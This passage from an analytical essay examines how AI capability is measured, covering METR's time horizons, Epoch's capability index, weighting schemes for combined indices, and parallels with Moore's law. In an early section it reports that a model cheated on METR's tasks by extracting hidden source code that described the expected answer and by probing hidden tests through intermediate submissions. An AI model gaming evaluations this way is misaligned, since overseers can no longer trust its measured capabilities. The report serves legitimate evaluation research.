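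Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If those five alone determined the result, passing three of them instead of two would raise a system's success rate from 40 to 60 percent and, at a slope of 0.6, multiply its horizon by about 2.5. The shorter tasks make the estimate more stable, but they reveal little about the limit of a system that passes nearly all of them. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

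The same tasks leave plenty of room at 80% success, which is why Marcus thinks the concern about the ceiling is misplaced. But the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind, so at 3.6 months per doubling it reaches the same ceiling only about eight months later.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

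METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. The top of that range is at least 24 times the bottom. That is a difference of at least 4.6 doublings, which would take more than a year at the recent rate of progress. METR does not consider any of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do.

Adding longer tasks is expensive because somebody has to do them. The blog post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost of timing a person is proportional to the length of the task, so it doubles whenever the horizon does. At the rate reported in November, that is every 3.6 months, compared with about every four years for the cost of a new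 chip factory under Rock's law.

METR has also tried a measure that isn't limited by the length of its longest task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1.5 percent. The $2,500 figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

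The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks so that longer horizons could be measured, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. Using estimates makes it practical to include week-long tasks, but errors in the estimates also make the measured horizon less accurate.

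### A week in the test, two hours in the office

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's daily work. The people it times are like new hires or freelancers working on an unfamiliar project. To measure how much familiarity matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few software problems from METR's own work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the software. The AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the employees' times.

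The test tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a clear definition of success. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But AI systems did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

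OpenAI has since published figures on the use of AI agents in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often they complete tasks without help:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest rate. The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times as long as the October horizon. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who already know the project, their familiarity could explain much of the gap.

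Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The investor and writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. OpenAI's figures for March and October fit this claim. By the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, because the curve became flatter as the 50 percent horizon lengthened.

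Those two values lie far outside the data, so they are only an illustration. But they show that Naam can be right about reliable performance even though the 50% horizon on real work has been growing quickly. So the near-identical doubling times that Kwa and colleagues found at 50% and 80% may not hold outside the benchmarks.

### What a shared rate would be good for

METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon can describe everything an AI system does. METR's measure could still be useful for forecasting if horizons grow at similar rates for most kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

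If the length of task AI can complete grows exponentially at the same rate in two kinds of work, one lags the other by a constant amount of time. Suppose AI can complete tasks in some office job only a tenth as long as those in METR's tests, and both lengths double every four months. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so AI reaches any given length in the office job about 13 months later. A forecaster who overestimated the length tenfold would therefore be wrong about the date by little more than a year.

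Errors in the rate are much more damaging. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and estimated that AI would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of one 40-hour week in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach a working month in the spring of 2027. If it doubled at the rate found for self-driving, it would get there in early 2030. The case for forecasting therefore depends on whether AI improves at work outside the benchmarks as fast as it does at software or only as fast as it does at driving. The study of nine benchmarks and the results on messy tasks favour a shared rate, but only for work that computers can score.

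With the tasks it added in November, METR has begun to test other kinds of work. In one, AI systems design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings show improvement but not its size, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

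## Do these curves measure anything that can double?

A time horizon can double, because it is a number of hours, but nobody has shown that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable. Doubling has no real meaning for the ECI, because Epoch AI set its zero by convention. Even so, the two measures show much the same progress, which looks like an exponential curve when plotted as time horizons and a straight line when plotted as ECI scores.

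### Fifteen points a year, or eight times

When the ECI was new, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's answers to common questions about the index. At 15 points a year, that makes three doublings a year, or one every four months. Suppose a system starts at 150 points and two hours:

| Year | ECI | Gain in the year | Horizon | Gain in the year |
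|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | | 2 hours | |
| 1 | 165 | 15 points | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 15 points | 128 hours | 112 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 15 points | 1,024 hours | 896 hours |

This progress looks steady on the ECI but explosive in hours. The conversion also works for the slower period before April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year. That is equivalent to the hours doubling every 7.2 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months.

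Ho and colleagues derived a similar conversion from the data. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is capability on the scale they used before Epoch introduced the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a C of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That gap of 0.84 became 20 points on the ECI. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.69/3.69 = 0.19, which is about 4.5 ECI points. The line accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the median for single benchmarks was 62 percent.

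How well does the rule work for individual models? Epoch's data include both measures for many of them, with horizons from METR's original tasks. Starting from GPT-4, with 125.8 points and 5.4 minutes, and allowing one doubling per 5 points gives:

| Model | ECI | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.1 | 17 minutes | 30 minutes |
| o1 | 142.3 | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
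| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 90 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 94 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 152 minutes | 289 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 154 minutes | 137 minutes |

The predictions are wrong by up to a factor of 2.3. All three Claude models do better than predicted, which fits Anthropic's focus on long software tasks. Some of the error is noise, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The conversion therefore works well for tracking the trend but poorly for comparing two models.

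It also predicted later models' results fairly well. Epoch AI's trend for the leading models, extended to early September 2026, gives about 165 points, 15 more than GPT-5. Those 15 points correspond to three doublings of the time horizon. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks is about three and a half hours, so three doublings make about 28 hours. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week.

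The 2024 speedups fit less well. If 5 points always went with one doubling, both measures should have sped up by the same percentage, but Epoch found that the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April and the time horizon by only 40 percent in October. The difference may not be real, because the 90 percent interval for the ECI's speedup runs from 30 to 210 percent.

Transistors offer the same choice of scale. One can plot the count, which grows exponentially, or the number of doublings, which grows linearly. Everyone agrees that the count is the quantity being measured and that the doublings are a convenient way to plot it, but there is no such agreement about AI.

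### Where the size of a point comes from

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures have no unit of capability and mostly show which model is better, but not by how much. Claims such as "progress is slowing" or "this model was a big leap" need a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement.

A plain benchmark score illustrates this. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60. Adding 100 easy questions that both answer correctly changes the scores to 70 and 80 percent. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them halves even though neither has changed. The score has a true zero and true multiples only as a measure of questions answered correctly. Lewis compares it with a footballer's sprint speed, which is a proper physical quantity but does not tell us how many times better one footballer is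 than another.

The ECI avoids this problem by allowing for each benchmark's difficulty. But Epoch AI's formula assumes a logistic curve, and Lewis objects that this assumption fixes the size of every step. On a logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 percent, from 73 to 88, and from 88 to 95 are equal steps. If scores rose in a straight line up to the maximum, the last step would be about a third as large as the first. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both kinds of curve, and that the two fitted the data almost equally well. He concedes that choosing between them would hardly change the overall trend.

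But a bigger change of scale would fit just as well. Let

S = 2^((ECI − 130)/5).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then has a value of 1 and GPT-5 has 16. If one converts each benchmark's difficulty in the same way and calls it B, Epoch's formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (B/S)^(7.2 × α)),

where α is the benchmark's slope, as before. This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Yet S grows eightfold in a year in which the ECI rises by 15 points. No benchmark result could ever favour one version over the other, so the choice between a straight line and an exponential has to come from somewhere else.

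Epoch says its scale is linear, and that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The points are equal in one sense, because on a given benchmark every 10-point gain multiplies the odds corresponding to a model's score by the same factor. That factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML, because their slopes differ. The claim about impressiveness is harder to defend, since it depends on what impresses people. Epoch also warns that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points.

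METR's original time horizons for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about 9 seconds, 5.4 minutes and 137 minutes. The second step was larger than the first in minutes added (about 132 versus 5), but smaller as a ratio (about 25-fold versus 36-fold).

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes added to the horizon | 5 | 132 |
| Doublings of the horizon | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Ho and colleagues' scale | 1 (for comparison) | perhaps 2 |
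| Many people's impression | larger | smaller |

Lewis cites the last two rows from Ho and colleagues, who suggested that sparse data on the early models or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might explain the difference. Both explanations are reasonable, but without an agreed unit we can't easily tell whether the scale or the impression needs correcting.

### Does human time exaggerate the progress?

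METR's measure has a better claim to be something that can double. A horizon of zero means that the system cannot do even the shortest task, and two hours is twice one hour however one sets up the statistics. Lewis accepts this, but doubts that hours are proportional to ability. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty:

time = k × 10^(difficulty − ability),

where k is a constant. If so, a system that masters slightly harder tasks each month, by equal steps of difficulty, will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential would come from how people slow down on hard tasks and not from how AI improves.

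His better evidence is that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with about 6 percentage points per doubling. This pattern depends on which tasks METR chose. If there were ten tasks lasting 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on up to 512, each additional task a system mastered would add 10 percentage points and double the horizon. If the tasks were evenly spaced in hours instead, later doublings would add more to the score than earlier ones. The horizon would be about the same with either set, because it depends on the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, not on how many tasks are shorter or longer than that.

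Research on human test-takers supports him more directly. According to Lewis, studies usually find that people's completion times differ by a constant factor, so a more able person might take half as long on both easy and hard tasks. METR's comparison of contractors with its own, much faster staff also suggests this. This evidence makes his formula plausible. It also implies that timing faster people would divide every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, which is reassuring for forecasts.

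It cannot show, however, that difficulty is the true scale and time is a distorted one. For that claim, Lewis relies on intuition. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which he finds absurd.

But every doubling adds more than everything that came before it. The same was true of transistor production in some years, and nobody sees that as a reason to stop counting transistors. Lewis's example shows that people do not think of ability as a number of hours, but it gives no reason to doubt that hours can be used to forecast which tasks AI will be able to complete.

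Whether a doubled horizon is twice as useful depends on the other work a project requires, such as checking. Suppose an AI system does a 32-hour project in pieces and a person checks each piece. When the pieces grow from one hour to two, the number of checks falls from 32 to 16. If each check takes ten minutes regardless of the piece's length, the person's time halves, from 320 minutes to 160. If a check takes ten minutes per hour of work checked, the person saves no time. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software developers found effects ranging from 20 percent slower to 20 percent faster work, with many caveats.

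### Tests that fit the models of the day

People design new benchmarks to separate existing models. A test that all of them pass or all of them fail can't do this, so designers look for questions that the best current models get partly right. Lewis argues that this could have produced some of the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time.

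He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's tasks have a similar divide. Roughly the shortest quarter are single software actions, and most of the others need many steps. Tasks with many steps separate models more sharply. For example, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time does so 67 percent of the time. Lewis observes that models' completion rate on METR's tasks began to rise faster around when they mastered the short ones.

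Epoch's formula accounts for slope, so steeper slopes do not by themselves make the ECI rise faster. A rise in score from 27 to 73 percent counts as 20 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, but only 10 points if the slope is 0.2. The distortion arises if Epoch underestimates the new slopes. Steady progress of 8.3 points a year would appear as 15.5 only if the estimated slopes were little more than half the true ones. Errors that large are possible with sparse data, but Lewis does not show that they occurred.

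For METR's horizon, he gives a more concrete example. If one changes the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25 percent. This happens because a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks, and perfect results on the short ones make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. This is a real flaw, because a model that does better should not get a lower value, but 25 percent is only 0.4 doublings. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, the horizon grew from about 6 minutes to 12 hours, or nearly seven doublings. The old trend of one doubling every seven months would have given between three and four. An error of 0.4 doublings cannot explain much of the acceleration, even allowing for METR's change of tasks in between.

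The more convincing version of Lewis's argument is that the ECI came to measure something slightly different. If newer tests depend more on reasoning, a model that is especially good at reasoning will rise faster on the index than it would have on the old mix of tests. The acceleration would then be real for mathematics and programming but exaggerated for AI in general. This agrees with Epoch's own caution about tasks whose answers are hard to check. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML also fits this explanation, though its data are limited. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

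If a company splits one improvement into several releases, more models set records in a short time, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI also ruled out this distortion by repeating its analysis with values filled in for every day between releases, which led to the same overall conclusion. This removes the effect of release timing but doesn't correct for changes in the tests.

### How temperature got its unit

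Temperature once posed a similar problem. People could tell that one thing was hotter than another long before they knew what "twice as hot" might mean. Early thermometers relied on liquids that expand when heated, but each liquid expands a little differently, so a mercury and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between. Each also has a limited range, because mercury freezes in extreme cold and alcohol boils at moderate heat. Benchmarks have a limited range too, since they cannot separate models that all score near zero or near the maximum.

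Lewis draws on Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* to describe how theory and instruments gradually corrected each other. The decisive theory came from heat engines, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used in the nineteenth century to define temperature without relying on any particular liquid. An ideal engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives the rest to a cold body. The ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given off depends only on the two temperatures, so one can define the ratio of the temperatures as equal to it. If the engine takes in two units of heat for every unit it gives off, the hot body is twice as hot as the cold one. This scale has a true zero, and physicists can use it to check any thermometer.

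The history shows that a vague idea can become a measurable quantity. AI is in some ways easier to study than human intelligence, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results. The scaling laws for prediction error are also unusually regular, and Lewis mentions them as a possible starting point for a theory.

The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Mercury and alcohol thermometers nearly agreed, so people could treat their differences as small errors to explain, but the ECI and the time horizon differ in the basic shape of the curve. Freezing and boiling water gave instrument makers fixed points that stayed the same as thermometers improved, whereas people keep replacing AI benchmarks as models improve. Early users could compare thermometer readings with their own sense of hot and cold, on which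 people largely agree, but people agree much less about how capable AI is.

### Counting in dollars

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. Money has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. It also provides a common scale for things that can't be compared on any benchmark, such as a translated contract and a repaired program. If customers will pay twice as much for one system as for another, the first is worth twice as much to them, at least for the work they have in mind. A rise in unemployment or output also matters in itself, whereas it is unclear why an ECI of 300 would matter.

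Buyers' willingness to pay is rarely visible, though. Revenue is the price times the amount sold, and both can change while the technology stays the same. If a company halves its price and customers use three times as much, its revenue rises by 50 percent without any change in the model. If several companies release equally good improvements at once, competition may force prices down so far that revenue stays flat and most of the benefit goes to customers.

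A small difference in ability can also lead to a large difference in income. If two models cost the same and one is slightly better, most customers may choose the better one. Lewis finds the same pattern in football, where the best players earn many times more than ordinary professionals without running many times faster.

Adoption also takes time. A company may need a year to reorganise its work around a model that could have done the job on the day of its release, so this year's spending partly reflects last year's models. Lewis observes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to see. Both can be true, but revenue or investment would give a very different doubling time from employment.

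Adjusting prices for quality has the same problem. Economists who tried this for computers had to decide how much better a new computer was than an old one, which is what money was supposed to measure.

Even for Moore's law, the doubling time depends on what is measured. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, but the industry's sales took about five. An engineer needed the transistor figure to plan the next generation of chips, while an investor needed the sales figure to decide whether to pay for the factory.

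## What would have to hold for a law of general functionality?

A law of general functionality would have to combine many functions into one number, and that number would have to keep doubling at a steady rate. Even if each function grows steadily, most averages of functions that grow at different rates do not. Someone also has to decide how much each function counts, and the functions need a shared reason to keep improving.

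### Averaging two functions

Suppose function A doubles every 4 months and function B every 20, about the rates METR found for software tasks and for self-driving. Both start at 1:

| Months | A | B | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 2 | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 4 | 514 | 64 | 4 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 8 | 16,388 | 512 | 8 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it doubles every 6.7 months from start to finish. With weights that add up to 1, its growth rate is the weighted average of the separate rates:

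g = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + …

The combined rate g is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15 doublings per month. If the weights and the separate rates stay constant, so does g.

The plain mean doubles faster over time because A makes up more and more of it. It doubles 4.1 times in the first 20 months, 4.9 times in the next 20 and 5.0 times in the last 20. If B stopped working at month 60, the mean would fall by only 0.02 percent.

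The minimum grows at a constant rate in the table only because B is the slower function and doesn't start ahead of A. If B started at 16, the minimum would follow A and double every 4 months until A caught up in month 20. After that, it would follow B and double every 20 months. Of the three averages, only the geometric mean grows at a constant rate whatever the starting values.

Each average fits a different situation. The plain mean fits functions that can substitute for each other. For example, a company looking for new drugs might test molecules in a simulation or with laboratory robots, and if one more test of either kind is equally useful, it can add the numbers of tests together. The geometric mean fits functions that each keep the same share of a user's budget as they get cheaper. The minimum fits a job that needs every function. If a delivery robot has to plan a route and carry a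 parcel for every delivery, the slower function limits how many parcels it can deliver.

Many users are somewhere in between, because they do equal amounts of both kinds of work, one after the other. Their overall speedup is the harmonic mean, 1/(0.5/32,768 + 0.5/8) ≈ 16. Although A has become 32,768 times faster, the speedup for the whole job is only twice B's.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats these averages as members of one family:

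M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It is 1 for the plain mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and for very negative p it approaches the minimum. The paper describes the minimum as impractical, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and suggests averaging a system's score over a range of exponents. This is a sensible way to reward balanced abilities, but if the abilities grow exponentially and the range includes exponents above zero, the averaged score will eventually follow the fastest-growing ability.

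### Weights, units and new functions

Even with the geometric mean, the choice of weights can put the doubling time almost anywhere between 4 and 20 months:

| Weight of A | Doubling time | Level after 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3 months | 18 |
| 50% | 6.7 months | 512 |
| 90% | 4.3 months | about 14,000 |

The weights could come from spending, hours of work or the number of tasks, and each would give different weights. The weights also change over time. If customers shift their spending towards A and its weight rises from 10 to 50 percent, the doubling time falls from 14.3 to 6.7 months, although neither function is improving any faster. Fixed weights prevent this, but they go out of date. A basket based on what people did with computers in 1971 would give no weight to searching the web.

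Units matter less for the geometric mean than for the plain mean. Measuring B in minutes instead of hours multiplies the geometric mean by a constant, so its growth does not change. The same switch reduces the plain mean's growth over the 60 months from 16,388-fold to 545-fold. However, the geometric mean requires every function to be measured on a scale with a true zero, which Epoch's index does not have.

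New functions are harder to include. If a function's level is zero at the start, the geometric mean is zero too, so later growth can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Suppose function C first works in month 40, at a level of 1. We could assign it a tiny starting value instead of zero, but the result would depend on the value we chose. If the index has three equally weighted functions, C's arrival multiplies it by 10 with a starting value of 0.001, and by 100 with a starting value of 0.000001.

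Another solution is to compare only functions that exist at both ends of each period. The index then covers A and B until month 40 and all three afterwards. If C doubles every 4 months, the index reaches about 810 in month 60 instead of 512. But the arrival of C itself adds nothing to the index, even if it is the most important event of the five years.

This could leave out most of the progress in AI. Hernandez and Brown suspect that creating a capability for the first time may represent a 100-fold or greater gain in efficiency. For example, they think an earlier game-playing method might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation to match the Go program AlphaGo. These are guesses, since nobody has run the older method on that scale.

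A fixed basket can work well within one field. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 practical planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. On the same hardware, the total time commercial software needed to solve them halved every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold. Moore's law brought a gain of about 1,500-fold over the same period. The software trend was smooth partly because the benchmark combines many problems of different difficulty.

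The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown know of no related field with faster measured progress in algorithms over those years. Still, the benchmark shows that one doubling time can describe progress on many problems. These problems were all of one kind, the set stayed the same, and seconds were a natural unit for all of them.

### Can theory supply the weights?

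Weights would be less arbitrary if they followed from a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that a computer could simulate. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the rewards add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

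Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all environments with computable rules. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows it will do best, on average, if simple environments count for more.

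This solves the problem of new functions, because the sum already includes every possible task. It also ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is only one environment among many. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs and testing agents on the environments those programs describe. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness began to explore whether this could become a practical test.

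A deeper objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single command for "play chess", chess would have an enormous weight. Here the language is set by the "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes each weight by at most a constant factor, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

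But the constant can be huge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, imagine an environment in which the agent's first action brings either the highest reward forever or none. They choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They prove that a suitable machine can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, close to the top score. A different machine can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on the original machine, close to zero.

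Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. One could allow only machines whose programs translate easily into those of a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose that standard machine.

The weights also have little to do with what people want from computers. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with programs of up to 100 bits determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments are more complex. A page of English contains roughly 3,000 bits even when heavily compressed, so translating a particular contract would add practically nothing to the score.

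Finally, the score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep doubling. Leike and Hutter mention a natural choice of weights under which an agent that acts at random scores one half, and no agent could score twice as much.

### Six conditions

Moore's law met six conditions for several decades, and a law of general functionality would have to meet them too:

1. The unit stays the same.
2. There is room for many doublings.
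3. Most functions improve for a common reason.
4. People agree on the weights and keep them fixed.
5. The effort behind the improvement keeps growing.
6. The measure still works when people make it their target.

Moore's law met the fourth condition automatically because it tracked only one quantity. If its unit or weights change, an index of several functions can speed up even when none of those functions is improving faster.

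Room for improvement matters because a function that reaches its limit slows the whole index. If A stopped improving in month 60, the geometric mean would then double only every 40 months. METR's time horizon has no formal maximum, but a person's working life is limited. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, or 2,000 40-hour weeks, so going from a work week to a career takes about 11 doublings. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled more than 24 times since 1971. If the horizon is now a work week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a whole career in a little over three years. Longer tasks need teams, and the time they take depends on how well people work together.

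Functions with a common cause can improve at different rates. Suppose computing power doubles every 4 months, A is proportional to computing power, and B is proportional to its fifth root. A then doubles every 4 months and B every 20, as in the first table. If computing power slows to doubling every 8 months, the doubling time rises to 8 months for A, 40 for B and 13.3 for their geometric mean. A forecaster needs only the trend in computing power and an exponent for each function.

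The average growth of many functions can be smooth even if they have no common cause. If the yearly growth of each of 100 unrelated functions varies with a standard deviation of one doubling, the growth of their average varies by only a tenth of a doubling. But a customer can learn very little from such an average about the one function they need. Training computation is the best candidate for a common cause in AI, though researchers disagree about how much separate work each ability takes.

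The effort has to grow because, at least for chips, each doubling took more research than the last. Hernandez and Brown think rising investment probably helped sustain progress in AI algorithms as well. Private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. But effort also depends on what companies decide. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had paused some of their training over safety concerns.

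The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. When money or reputation depends on a measure, people look for the easiest way to raise it, even if that makes it less informative. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure can remain informative if the easiest way to raise it also produces what it stands for. This was true of the transistor count until about 2004, because until then smaller transistors also made computers faster, but it was not true of the nanometre names of chip generations.

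Tests of intelligence have the same weakness. Legg and Hutter describe a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell programs from people by their typed conversation. The organisers restricted the topics to make the contest easier, and the most successful programs concentrated on imitating human mistakes. A program with separate routines for number sequences, shapes and analogies could also get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else.

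Even the universal score is open to this in principle. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can get close to the highest score by memorising what AIXI would do in the first steps, if later rewards count for little. Evaluators can make memorisation harder by keeping their tasks secret and writing new ones, but replacing the tasks also changes the basket.

### The chip industry's own list

The chip industry faced a version of this problem around 2010. Engineers were adding functions to chips that do not automatically improve as transistors shrink, such as radios, sensors and power control. Arden, Brillouët and colleagues, in the *"More-than-Moore" White Paper*, asked whether the industry could plan these functions with a roadmap, as it had planned transistor density. (The international roadmap organisation published the paper in 2010, according to conference slides on the website of the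 US standards agency NIST (2011).)

They listed five preconditions and explained how transistor density had met them:

| Precondition | Transistor density |
|---|---|
| A small set of measures that rise or fall for a long time | One measure was nearly enough |
| Agreement on the expected rate of progress | Most experts expected Moore's law to continue |
| A large market | The same technology served many products |
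| Willingness to share plans | Companies shared targets but not recipes |
| An existing community | American chipmakers were discussing a roadmap by 1985 |

Companies could share a roadmap because they could agree on how small transistors should become and still compete over what to build with them. For instance, the roadmap might specify a property that an insulating material needed without revealing how any company made the material.

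The newer functions did not fit so easily. An image sensor and a radio filter have to be good at different things, so no one measure suits both. Engineers said of tiny mechanical devices that "one product = one process", meaning that each product needed its own manufacturing method. To show how the method would work, Arden and colleagues made a table of hypothetical ratings, in which radio components scored high and sensors very low for having a usable measure.

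Both lists include a measure, and the large market helps pay for the growing effort. Agreement, sharing and a community are needed to plan progress together, but a trend can exist without them. Transistor counts doubled for decades before the first national roadmap. The white paper does not list weights, because a measure of one technology needs none. It also largely assumes there is room for improvement, which made sense for transistors but is riskier for functions in general.

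Instead of looking for one law, Arden and colleagues proposed to work backwards from what people will need. One sketches several future markets, works out which functions they require and then looks for components that many of those functions share. If function j uses d(i, j) units of component i, and market k needs f(j, k) units of function j, the demand for the component is

N(i) = Σ d(i, j) × f(j, k), summed over all functions and markets.

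A component with high demand in every scenario deserves a roadmap. Power transistors are a good example, since both electric cars and energy-saving homes need them. The forecast for these transistors would still hold if only one of the two markets grew.

AI meets the condition of wide use better than these devices did, because the same language model can translate a contract and repair a program. Under this approach, forecasts would cover what such functions share, such as computing power and training data, but not how much each function improves as a result.

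### Starting from the difficulty of the task

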